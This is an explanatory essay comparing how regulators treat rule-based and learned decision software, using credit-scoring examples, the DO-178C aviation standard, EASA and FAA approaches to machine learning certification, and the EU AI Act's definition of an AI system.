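# Should regulation treat rule-based automation differently from learned AI systems?

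## What rule-based and learned systems are, and what the dispute is about

Banks, airlines, hospitals and tax offices use software to make decisions, or to prepare decisions for people to approve. A *rule-based system* is software whose decision logic people worked out and wrote as code. A *learned system* is software whose decision logic came, wholly or partly, from fitting a model to records of past cases, which means adjusting the numbers in a formula until its outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible.

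Regulators disagree about whether rule-based and learned systems should face different requirements. Aviation software standards, the EU AI Act, medical device rules and bank model guidance each sort software into groups with different obligations, but they define those groups differently. A company whose program falls into a more heavily regulated group has to produce more evidence before using or selling it.

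### Three programs for one loan decision

Suppose a bank has to decide whom to refuse a home equity line of credit, which is a loan secured on the applicant's house.

The bank's credit committee could agree on a rule to refuse anyone who owes more than 60 per cent of their card limit or has missed a payment in the past twelve months. A programmer turns that rule into one line of code with two conditions. People set the logic, and anyone who opens the file can see both conditions and how they combine. The code does not include the committee's reasons, such as why it chose 60 per cent and not 50, though the minutes might.

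Lenders more often use a points scorecard. Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, built one from the records of 10,459 applicants, which the credit-scoring company FICO had released together with a note of who later fell more than 90 days behind. They cut each characteristic into bands and gave each band a "weight of evidence", the logarithm of how common the band is among defaulters relative to everyone else. Logistic regression then found the multipliers *b* that best fit the outcomes in

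log(odds of default) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*w*₁ + *b*₂*w*₂ + … ,

where each *w* is the weight of evidence for the applicant's band. Rescaling turns the sum into points. The finished scorecard has 16 characteristics, and two of them look like this:

| Characteristic | Band | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | everyone | 385 |
| Card debt as a share of the limit | above 59.4% | −13 |
| | 26.3% to 59.4% | −3 |
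| | up to 26.3% | +8 |
| Average age of accounts | up to 59.3 months | −13 |
| | 59.3 to 80.4 months | 0 |
| | above 80.4 months | +8 |

A score of 500 means odds of 50 to 1 that the borrower repays, and every 20 points doubles the odds. The starting score of 385 therefore means odds of 50 × 2^(−115/20), about 0.93 to 1, or a 52 per cent chance of default, which is the default rate in the data. Moving from the lowest debt band to the highest lowers the score by 21 points and slightly more than halves the odds of repayment. A reader can work all of this out by hand from the table.

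The regression set most of this logic, but an algorithm proposed the bands and the analysts merged some by hand. For instance, they joined two bands for the time since the last late payment because FICO required the predicted risk to move in one direction as that time grew. The scorecard is still a learned system because fitting set part of its logic.

Bücker and colleagues also fitted an ensemble of 10,000 decision trees to the same records. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests that ends in a number. The method, called boosting, adds trees one at a time, fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and sums the trees' outputs. People chose the data, the number of trees and their depth, while the fitting procedure determined every test and number in the trees.

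The bank could print all of the tens of thousands of tests in such an ensemble, and each would be legible. But no line would state what card debt does to an application, because the effect can depend on everything else in the record. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) contrasts this with a scorecard, in which using 85 per cent of a credit limit carries the same weight of evidence in a spotless fifteen-year file as in a two-year file with recent late payments. Boosted trees can treat the two differently, which may assess the risk better but makes refusals harder to explain. In one of the paper's simulated cases, changing the group of successful applicants used for comparison switched the main reason for an applicant's poor score from late payments to card debt, even though the model and the applicant's record stayed the same.

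Banks accept this for the sake of accuracy. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which ensembles gained 3 to 5 points of AUC, which measures how well a model ranks defaulters as riskier than non-defaulters. On the FICO records, the gain over the scorecard was slight, and a more flexible form of logistic regression performed best.

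### Five properties that people run together

In arguments about regulating AI, people often use "learned" as shorthand for random, changing, unreadable and complicated, and official documents use the same shorthand. The US civil aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), refers to the "evolving, non-deterministic nature" of AI algorithms in its *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*. But only some learned systems fit that description. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) describes AI that has finished its training before use as "fixed and deterministic".

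Whether people wrote a program's logic or a computer fitted it is a fact about the program's history, which the finished code may not show. For *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*, Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020) ran a rule-learning algorithm on the FICO records to imitate a loan officer. It produced two rules. The first approves applicants whose card debt is at most 60 per cent of the limit, who kept more than 85 per cent of their credit agreements free of late payments, whose accounts are more than four years old on average, and who had no late payments in the past year. The second approves anyone with debt of at most 40 per cent of the limit and no credit inquiries in two years. The researchers had replaced the fitted thresholds with nearby round numbers to make the rules "more human-like". A committee could have written the same rules. *Boolean Decision Rules via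 Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018) describes the algorithm, which searches combinations of conditions for a short set of rules that makes few errors. It measures length as one unit per rule plus one per condition, so the two loan rules have a total length of eight.

The term "rule-based" is also used inconsistently. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) calls points tables "rule-based algorithms" even when a computer fitted the points to data. A table fitted this way is a learned system, even though it looks like a set of hand-written rules.

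A system is *deterministic* if it gives the same output whenever the input and the internal state are the same. All three lending programs are deterministic. The ensemble, for example, adds up the same 10,000 numbers for the same applicant every time. Chatbots seem not to be, since asking one the same question twice usually produces two different answers. This is partly deliberate, because the software picks each next word at random, with some words more likely to be picked than others. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which this random choice was turned off and a frozen language model was sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The model still gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), after which 992 gave his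 birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The cause was the software that ran the model. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and the server changed that order depending on how many other requests it was handling. Once the researchers kept the order constant, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the fix lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42. So a frozen neural network can be deterministic if its operator accepts the slower speed. Hand-written programs can be random too, for example when a bank's code picks one in fifty applications at random for a human to check.

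A *frozen model* is a learned model that does not change after it goes into use, while an *adaptive system* keeps changing its own behaviour during use. The FAA calls these "learned" and "learning" AI and wants different safety methods for each. Engineers can examine a frozen model before it is used in flight, and do the same for every retrained version. They cannot approve each version of an adaptive system, so their evidence has to cover the learning process itself, which the FAA regards as a matter for research. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a draft aviation standard for machine learning from SAE International and EUROCAE, excludes adaptive models from its first issue.

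Adaptation does not require machine learning. The committee could write a rule that lowers the debt limit by one point after every month in which arrears exceed 3 per cent. Frequent changes also don't make a system adaptive if people make them. XCON, a program of hand-written rules that configured computers for the manufacturer DEC in the 1980s, grew to 6,200 rules in seven years. Its maintainers changed about half of the rules every year and found the program increasingly hard to alter.

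Hand-written code can also become opaque, even if it doesn't change, when fewer people are able to understand it. The French tax authority writes and maintains the program that calculates the country's income tax, in a custom language that dates from 1990. According to *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2020), the authority had lost expertise, and its staff relied on workarounds to keep up with changes in the law. The researchers who worked on modernising the system had to reverse-engineer it first. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) calls the program fragile and warns that it may contain mistakes. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, reviewed 69 ageing government systems in 2025 and identified the 11 most in need of modernisation. Eight of those used outdated programming languages, and fewer and fewer people have the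 skills to support the two Treasury systems among them.

A system's size is also a poor guide to how easy it is to understand. The 16-line scorecard is simple, but one of its lines is "ExternalRiskEstimate", a figure much like a credit score, and the table doesn't show how it was calculated. Hind and colleagues dropped this characteristic from their own work because it made explanations more opaque. A list of fixed loan limits for 30,000 postcodes would be enormous, but any clerk could look up a line of it. The fitting technique is a poor guide too. Bücker and colleagues used boosting to produce 10,000 trees, while *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* uses it to produce a points table that people can add up by hand.

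### Verification and validation

*Verification* means showing that a system meets its stated requirements. *Validation* means showing that the requirements, or a model's outputs, are right for the real task. (Bank guidance uses "validation" more broadly, for independent review of a model.)

The committee's rule is easy to verify. A tester enters applicants with debts of 59, 60 and 61 per cent, with and without a missed payment, and checks that the program refuses the right ones. The test doesn't show whether people above 60 per cent fail to repay. Hind and colleagues' two rules matched the real repayment outcome in 71 per cent of cases, so code that implements them flawlessly would pass verification and still misjudge 29 applicants in every 100. Deciding whether that is good enough is part of validation, and depends on the consequences of the errors and what the bank would do otherwise.

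A learned system can fail validation because its training records reflect the habits of the people who made them. Bücker and colleagues give the example of loans with a second borrower. If loan officers added one mainly when the applicant looked weak, second borrowers will be associated with default in the data. Even if the code reproduces the fitted formula exactly, a model trained on those records will raise an applicant's score when the second borrower drops out, which is the opposite of what a lender wants.

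Verifying a learned system is difficult partly because someone has to specify what it should do. The bank can set a target for the tree ensemble as a whole, such as a minimum accuracy on applications kept out of the training data, and test whether the ensemble meets it. But the bank can't specify what each individual tree should do.

### Three views

Those who want separate rules for learned systems base their case on that missing link between requirement and code. The FAA argues that AI is "learned, rather than designed", so existing software guidance, which relies on a designer who can explain every part, does not apply to it. The agency still expects its broader performance-based regulations to remain adequate for frozen models, so it is asking for new kinds of evidence under the existing safety duties.

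Others favour *technology-neutral rules*, a single set for all software, scaled to what a program does and how bad its failure would be, regardless of how it was built. They argue that an applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses is harmed just as much whether a committee wrote the rule or a model learned it.

There is also a case for regulating systems differently based on some other property. Regulation could separate adaptive systems from frozen ones, opaque programs from readable ones, or, as in bank model guidance, programs that count as "models" from those that don't. On this view, whether people wrote a program's logic or it was learned from data is at best a rough proxy for what makes the program risky.

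Much of the disagreement is about facts. One question is whether rule-based software is easier to verify than learned systems, which the French tax program gives us reason not to assume. If it is easier, that supports separate rules for learned systems. Another question is whether learned systems harm more people, or harm them in ways that are harder to notice and contest. If they do not, the argument for separate treatment rests on verification alone.

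The line between rule-based and learned systems may also be hard to draw in practice. If the definition depends on who set the logic, regulators would have to decide how to classify scorecards whose bands analysts merged by hand and fitted rules whose thresholds someone rounded. A lender could also have an employee retype Hind and colleagues' two rules and present them as the committee's own.

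## The case for separate rules: aviation software

The case for separate rules is strongest in aviation. Authorities have long required makers of critical flight software to document how every part of the code traces to a reviewed requirement. Programmers can do this for logic they wrote themselves, but nobody can do it for the parameters of a learned model. Regulators in Europe and the United States are therefore working out what evidence to accept instead.

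### DO-178C, step by step

Manufacturers usually show that airborne software is fit for use by following DO-178C, a standard that the American organisation RTCA published in 2011. EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, issues the same text as ED-12C. The FAA and its European counterpart, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), accept the standard.

Before anyone writes code, safety engineers work out what would happen if each function of the aircraft failed or malfunctioned. The worst outcome determines the software's *assurance level*, a grade that sets how much evidence the software needs. DO-178C divides that evidence into objectives, such as checking that the requirements are consistent with each other.

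| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 71 | statements, decisions and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | statements and decisions |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 62 | statements |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | none |
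| E | No effect on safety | 0 | none |

The levels don't depend on how a program works inside. Code that moves an airliner's control surfaces is level A whether it has 50 lines or 500,000, and code that plays films on seat-back screens is usually level E.

Developers then write requirements in two layers. Suppose they are working on ground spoilers, the panels that rise from the wings after touchdown and press the aircraft onto its wheels. A high-level requirement describes what the software must do, which here is to deploy the spoilers after landing if the pilot has armed them. A low-level requirement is detailed enough for a programmer to turn straight into code. In this case, the software must deploy the spoilers if they are armed and the wheels are either carrying weight or spinning, which the programmer writes as one line with three conditions.

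*Traceability* means that the developers record the links between these layers in both directions. An inspector can point to any line of code and find the requirement it serves, or start from a requirement and find the lines that implement it. Sometimes developers add a detail that no higher requirement called for, such as ignoring wheel-speed readings that last less than half a second. They must then report it to the safety engineers, who check whether it creates a new hazard. (Spoilers that deploy half a second late might.)

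Testers derive their tests from the requirements. If a programmer forgot the arming condition, tests derived from the code would omit it too. The tests cover both normal inputs and abnormal ones, such as a dead sensor.

The last step is structural coverage analysis, which looks for behaviour that the requirements don't call for. The testers run all these tests and record which parts of the code ran. If some code never ran, someone has to find out why. The testers may have missed a case, the developers may never have written down a requirement, or the code may serve no purpose, in which case it should be removed.

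### Four tests out of eight

Levels C, B and A require increasingly strict test coverage. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false. Level A adds *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome while the others stay the same.

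The spoiler rule has the form "A and (B or C)". Three yes-or-no conditions can combine in eight ways, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Armed (A) | Weight on wheels (B) | Wheels spinning (C) | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | no | yes | no | no |

Tests 1 and 4 differ only in A, and the outcome changes. The same is true of tests 1 and 3 for B, and tests 2 and 3 for C. A decision with *n* separate conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, while testing every combination would take 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

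MC/DC makes testing at level A feasible, but it doesn't prove that the code is correct. Suppose the programmer put the brackets in the wrong place and wrote "(A and B) or C". The faulty code passes all four tests above, and those tests also achieve full MC/DC on it. Yet it would deploy the spoilers whenever the wheels spin, armed or not. Replacing test 4 with "not armed, no weight, wheels spinning" exposes the error and still gives full coverage. Finding such errors therefore depends a good deal on which cases the testers choose and on the reviewers who compare the code with the requirement.

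These steps also cannot catch a requirement that is itself wrong, which was a large part of the problem with the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software. DO-178C is mainly about verification. But it gives inspectors something to read at every stage, and when they find an error, they can follow the links to see where it was introduced.

### Why one test covers a neural network

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain why this method fails for neural networks. They are engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so they want to get such systems approved.

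A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. In a common design, each unit multiplies its inputs *x* by weights *w* that training has set, adds the products and a constant *b*, and passes on the result, or zero if the result is negative:

output = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*).

The code that runs the network is a short loop, repeated once for each unit. A few dozen lines can run a network with a million weights, and every input goes through all of those lines. The loop contains one decision, whether the unit's sum is below zero. With hundreds of units, a single input will almost certainly make some sums negative and others positive, so the decision goes both ways. One test then gives complete statement and decision coverage, and complete MC/DC because the decision has only one condition, but it shows how the network responds to only one input.

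Coverage fails for a neural network because it measures code, and the network's behaviour is in its weights. Traceability fails for the same reason. No requirement calls for weight number 40,312 to be 0.173, and changing it would slightly alter the outputs for many inputs. The lending ensemble of 10,000 trees is a mixed case. If the bank wrote the trees out as code, they would have real branches, and testers would need many different applicants to exercise them all. Testers could then learn something from coverage, even without a requirement for each tree.

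The joint committee that SAE International and EUROCAE set up in 2019 began with the same problem. Its 2021 statement of concerns, AIR6988, compares existing aviation standards with the way developers build machine learning. The two organisations summarised the gap in slides for a 2025 meeting with the FAA. In conventional engineering, people put their knowledge into requirements and design the software so that others can understand and audit it. In machine learning, data replace much of that knowledge, and the machine develops the low-level design.

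This argument holds even if learned systems are deterministic. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the outputs "neither random nor unpredictable". A frozen network that always gives the same output for the same input still has no traceable design, so requiring determinism would not solve the problem.

### Learning assurance

EASA's approach is to examine the learning process as well as the finished code. It calls this *learning assurance*, a set of planned steps to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the model meets its requirements and performs well on inputs it has never seen. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that it takes this approach because the behaviour of a learned system "may be difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements" and depends heavily on the data.

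Developers start by defining an *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which the model has to work. For a network that recommends a cruising altitude, the domain might limit aircraft weight, air temperature, wind, altitude and remaining distance. Defining the domain also helps developers choose data. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's latest draft guidance, reports that the agency treats the domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can show that an input fell within the conditions for which they have evidence, even though they can't connect the output to a rule.

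The data then need requirements of their own. Developers have to specify how complete and accurate the data must be and how they will check the labels. They also have to record which data and which training run produced each version of the model. Whether they can show completeness depends largely on the task. Five flight parameters, each divided into ten bands, make 100,000 combinations, and a developer can include examples of every one. But a small black-and-white camera image has 10,000 pixels, and nobody can cover every combination of their values. For a vision system, "complete" has to mean something looser, such as enough runways in enough kinds of weather.

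EASA also expects developers to quantify how well the model will perform on new inputs. The simplest way to bound its failure rate is by testing alone. If a model fails with probability *p* on each case, the chance that it passes all of *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* cases without a failure, developers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

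Aviation usually aims for fewer than one major failure per 100,000 flight hours and fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion. If each test case represented one flight hour, it would take 300,000 cases without a failure to support the first target and three billion to support the second. The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble future flights, so its validity depends heavily on the operational design domain and the data.

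Conventional software doesn't pass this test either. DO-178C produces no failure rate, and no one has shown by testing that a level A program fails less than once in a billion hours. Authorities accept such programs because of their reviews, links and coverage, and because software developed this way has a long record in service. A learned system has neither the links nor the record, so its developers have to rely on statistics, which can't demonstrate failure rates nearly as low as level A requires.

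### From one V to a W

Engineers draw conventional development as a V. Requirements and design run down the left side to the code, and tests run up the right side, ending with a check of the whole system against its original requirements. EASA and the standards committee add a second V for the learning, which makes a W.

On the way down the first V, developers set the requirements for the learned part, define its operational design domain, and collect and prepare data. At the bottom, they train the model. On the way up, they test it on data held out from training. The second V starts with this trained model. Engineers convert it into software and hardware for use in flight, then test it again, first as a component and then as part of the aircraft system.

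They need the second round because the network is usually trained on powerful computers but runs on the aircraft's much smaller one. Engineers may store the weights with fewer digits or use different software to run the network. Changes in rounding were enough to alter a chatbot's answers in the experiment described earlier, and a model that passed its tests on the ground might behave a little differently on board. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that engineers have to put the pieces together and compare the result with the trained model, because they can't check this piece by piece.

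The new process applies only to the *machine learning constituent*, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Engineers treat it as a single unit for assurance. A constituent for the cruise-altitude network would include the code that converts sensor readings into the network's inputs. The older standards still apply around the constituent. System engineers carry out the same kind of safety assessment as before, and the program that runs the network must satisfy DO-178C.

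The separate regime is narrower than it sounds because it adds requirements only for the part of the system whose logic was learned from data and does not change the assurance levels. Developers also can't get a lower level for a model just because it is a small part of a larger system.

The new process specifies what developers must show more clearly than how to show it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, points out that regulators have given no guidance on the tools and methods for meeting many of these objectives. MC/DC gives testers a definite stopping point, but they have no equivalent yet for deciding that a set of runway photographs is representative.

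### The draft standard

The committee has been turning these ideas into the draft standard ARP6983 / ED-324. The 2025 draft excludes adaptive models and covers only supervised learning, where developers train a model on examples labelled with the right answers. It goes no higher than level C, so developers can't use it for a function that the safety assessment puts at level A or B.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the regulators, has not agreed on guidance for those two levels. EASA has set the same ceiling for its first approvals. The limit fits the difficulties described above, since decision coverage becomes compulsory only at level B and MC/DC only at level A, and the most demanding failure targets also apply at these levels. For now, the separate regime therefore works partly as a ban. A company can use hand-written software to move an airliner's control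 surfaces, but there is no agreed way to get approval for a learned system that does the same job.

Neither body has published the standard yet. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. That August, the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. By June 2026, the planned date was the end of the year, according to the slides for *AI-based Tooling* (2026) from ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems. In October, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, due on 31 December 2026. Reports on practical use cases and on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, should follow in mid-2027.

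### EASA's rules, and the arrival of symbolic AI

In November 2025, without waiting for the standard, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents it as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety*, the draft focuses on data-driven AI, from basic assistance to teams of humans and machines. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes it as a generic framework that a second proposal is to build into the rules for particular areas of aviation. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency was moving towards those rules.

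Alongside the regulations, EASA publishes concept papers, which set out what it expects to require but aren't binding. Its first AI roadmap, from 2020, defined AI as "any technology that appears to emulate the performance of a human", which could easily have included a hand-written autopilot. Concept Paper Issue 02, from March 2024, recognised several kinds of AI but gave guidance only on machine learning. It also said that aviation's high safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based approaches, evidently because those companies thought logic written by people would be easier to get approved.

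Proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August, extends the guidance to some of that logic. EASA (2026) announced that the draft adds reinforcement learning, advanced automation and *symbolic AI*, which is software that draws conclusions from facts and rules that people encoded. Earlier EASA slides list expert systems as an example of symbolic AI, so XCON, with its 6,200 hand-written rules for configuring computers, would probably have counted as symbolic AI.

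According to mefby, the draft distinguishes symbolic AI from traditional programs, in which people write every rule into the code and can trace each one. In a symbolic system, a reasoning engine makes its own inferences from a store of knowledge. EASA therefore proposes a counterpart to learning assurance that requires developers to show that the knowledge is correct and complete.

The engineering argument for demanding special evidence also applies quite well to rules that people wrote. A program that advises diverted flights might hold 2,000 rules. One is that a wet runway reduces braking, and another is that an aircraft with reduced braking needs at least 2,000 metres of runway. People can trace each rule to a manual, but the engine that applies the rules is a general program. It finds rules that match the facts, applies them, and repeats the search. A few test cases might run all of the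 engine's code, as one input does for a neural network, and still leave most of the 2,000 rules unused. Full coverage of the engine's code would therefore not show how the rules behave in combination.

A programmer could also write the same 2,000 rules as ordinary conditions in the code. The program might then give the same advice, but the level C tests would have to reach every rule. EASA therefore has a reason to treat the two versions differently, because the old evidence works only for the one written as conditions.

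If mefby's account is right, EASA is dividing software according to whether requirements, code and behaviour stay connected. Learned systems lack that connection, and so do some systems that contain only human-written rules. This would be a better reason for separate rules than the origin of the logic, and it would change what aviation contributes to the wider debate.

Separate treatment need not be stricter. The blog also describes a proposal called "net safety benefit", under which an AI system that makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, within limits and never where a failure would be catastrophic. Certification has traditionally considered only what happens when a system fails. A hand-written collision warning might save just as many lives, but its makers would get no credit for that under the traditional approach, and it is hard to see an engineering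 reason for the difference.

### The FAA prefers to judge the finished model

The FAA agrees that learned systems need new evidence, but whereas EASA began by writing guidance for everyone, the FAA starts from individual applications and departs from its existing methods only where they clearly fall short. Its first approvals are for frozen models, which it calls "learned" AI, in less critical roles. It also sees experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as places to gain experience.

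Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is uneasy about the draft standard because it concentrates on how developers build a model and gives less attention to the model that ends up on the aircraft. In meetings with industry, the agency has listed properties that it wants applicants to specify and demonstrate. They include:

- how closely the outputs match the correct ones in the data, and how large an error to expect in use
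- how confident the developers can be in those figures, statistically
- how much the output changes when an input changes slightly
- what the model does inside its operational design domain, and what it does outside it
- whether the data cover all the valid inputs.

An inspector might ask how far the cruise-altitude network's advice is from the best altitude on average, and whether one extra degree of air temperature could change its recommendation by 4,000 feet. Such a large change would be a warning sign no matter how carefully the developers had managed their data.

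This preference matters for the question of separate rules because a regulator could measure most of these properties in any program. A hand-written formula for cruising altitude also has an average error and a sensitivity to temperature. The more a regulator relies on the finished product's behaviour, the less it matters whether people wrote the logic or a system learned it. Taken far enough, the FAA's approach would lead towards technology-neutral rules.

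Test results alone aren't enough to judge a learned model, though. A test result is meaningful only if the test cases are representative and the developers kept them out of the training data. An inspector can't check either condition by looking at the model, so someone has to examine the records of how the data were collected and used. The FAA has already accepted a standard that is largely about process, DO-178C, for conventional software. But software developed under DO-178C comes with requirements and code that an inspector can read, unlike the weights that even a careful training process produces.

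In the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE take a position close to the FAA's in one respect, treating a model in service as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. They also describe safety in machine learning as meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. These two ideas are hard to reconcile, because someone still has to decide how much error is safe.

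### The Collins cruise-level network

One learned system has already been through the FAA's process. Collins Aerospace makes a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilots. An existing algorithm can calculate this altitude but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins replaced it with a small neural network. The company and the FAA chose the function because little depends on it. The pilots decide whether to take the advice, and the function is level D.

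Bezzecchi and colleagues describe what happened next. One of them, Cofer, works for Collins, so this is partly the company's own account. Collins submitted a paper describing the network, its operational design domain, the source and preparation of the data, the training tools and settings, and the test results. The FAA then used an *issue paper*, a document in which it and an applicant agree on how an unusual feature can satisfy existing regulations. The two sides settled on a method of compliance that covers several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for aircraft equipment, and keeps the usual level of assurance for the network.

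Supporters of separate rules emphasize how much of this evidence was new. DO-178C doesn't cover the origin of training data or the settings of a training run, and the FAA thought it needed both. Deciding what evidence is needed for one network at a time is also slow. Another company with a similar product might have to negotiate its own agreement, and one that sells aircraft in Europe would have to satisfy EASA as well. A published standard for learned systems would save much of that effort.

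The case also supports technology-neutral rules, because the FAA needed no new regulation. It applied its ordinary safety requirements and levels, and changed only the kind of evidence it would accept. Someone who favours technology-neutral rules could accept this, since everyone has the same duty even though the proof varies with the technology. EASA's principle of proportionality also supports this view. EASA expects more assurance where people rely more heavily on a system, and it may not require a software tool to be qualified if someone independently checks everything the tool produces.

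The Collins approval is a doubtful precedent. At level D, DO-178C doesn't require structural coverage or tracing of code to low-level requirements, so the network was approved without having to meet the two requirements that neural networks can't satisfy. Approval at level C would be a much better test, and approval at level A looks unachievable with present methods.

Collins also had the advantage of knowing the right answer. Its engineers could run the original algorithm on the ground, for as many flights as they liked, and compare its recommendations with the network's. The researchers who trained networks to replace the lookup tables of the ACAS collision-avoidance system had the same advantage. Many of the uses that make machine learning attractive lack it. EASA's 2024 paper works through a system that guides landings by camera, and no existing algorithm recognises every runway in every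 kind of weather.

A hand-written program would have the same problem. A team could write rules for finding a runway in a picture, such as looking for two bright lines that converge towards the horizon, and trace every line of code to a low-level requirement. The program could pass all its requirement-based tests with full MC/DC, but the engineers would still need thousands of photographs, taken in rain, snow and low sun, to find out whether it recognises runways.

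## The EU AI Act's exclusion of human-written rules

An aircraft maker that avoids machine learning also avoids learning assurance, but its software still has to satisfy DO-178C. The EU AI Act, a 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has no such fallback. It covers almost the whole economy, including many areas where no authority inspects software. But it regulates only "AI systems", so the way a program was built helps decide whether the law applies at all. A program that meets the Act's definition may bring its maker a long list of duties, while one that doesn't brings none under the Act, even if it makes the same decisions about the same people.

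Legislators wanted a single law partly because AI spreads easily across sectors and borders. Recital 3, in the text from the Council of the EU (2024), adds that some member states were already considering rules of their own. (Recitals are the numbered explanations that come before the articles of an EU law.)

According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the Act. Most of its duties fall on *high-risk* systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others serve sensitive purposes, which the law firm Arthur Cox lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. Assessing creditworthiness comes under essential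 services.

A bank therefore has to ask what its program is for and whether it is an AI system. The committee's rule, the scorecard and the tree ensemble all judge applicants for credit, so the Act can treat them differently only if its definition of an AI system covers some of them and not others.

### The definition in Article 3(1)

Article 3(1) has seven elements, and six of them do little to separate rule-based systems from learned ones. An AI system must be machine-based, as all software is. It must operate with "varying levels of autonomy", but the European Commission takes this to exclude only systems that people control entirely by hand. A program that produces a recommendation by itself after an employee types in an applicant's card debt is autonomous enough to qualify. Adaptiveness is optional, since the definition says only that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".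 The Act therefore covers both frozen models and adaptive systems, whereas the draft aviation standard accepts only frozen models.

An AI system must also have objectives, which developers can state in the code or leave implicit in how the system behaves. It must produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. A loan refusal is one such output. These requirements are the same whether or not the program is deterministic.

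The remaining element is that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". To infer ordinarily means to draw a conclusion from premises. The Commission cites an international standard, ISO/IEC 22989, that defines inference this way and counts both facts and rules as premises. By that definition, the committee's program also infers, because it derives a refusal from the fact that an applicant owes 65 per cent of her card limit and the rule that anyone above 60 per cent is refused. Almost any program with an "if" statement would then be an AI system.

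Recital 12 adds another meaning of inference, the capability "to derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". The Commission places this mainly in the building phase, before a system goes into use, and places obtaining outputs from inputs mainly in the use phase. It argues that the words "infers how to" refer to building. Once in use, the bank's scorecard only adds up points, which is simpler than what much hand-written software does. The inference happened earlier, when the analysts fitted the scorecard to past applicants' records.

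On this reading, whether a system counts as AI depends on who or what set its decision logic. The definition therefore covers a frozen scorecard, which a fitting procedure produced, but not the committee's rule, which people wrote.

### Why recital 12 points both ways

The recital doesn't keep to that division. It says the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". (Natural persons are human beings, as opposed to companies.) The committee's rule fits that description. But the recital then lists two groups of techniques that enable inference: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which "infer from encoded knowledge or symbolic representation of the task to be solved".

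The European Commission's example of the second group is early expert systems for medical diagnosis. Developers encoded what a range of doctors knew, and the program drew conclusions from a patient's symptoms. People supplied all the rules in such a system, so one sentence of the recital seems to exclude it and another to include it. Data Protection Report, a legal blog, calls this a contradiction.

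The two sentences can be reconciled by looking at what happens to the rules after people have written them. The committee's rule specifies exactly when to refuse. Suppose the bank instead stored three statements:

- an applicant who owes more than 60 per cent of their card limit is stretched
- a stretched applicant with an irregular income is exposed to rising interest rates
- an exposed applicant should not get a variable-rate loan.

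A reasoning engine would have to chain all three statements together to reach a refusal that nobody had written down. Anyone can predict that refusal from three statements, but nobody could have worked out every chain in advance in a system with thousands of rules, such as XCON. On this reading, a program falls outside the Act only if people defined every step from input to output. EASA's draft guidance on symbolic AI relies on a similar distinction.

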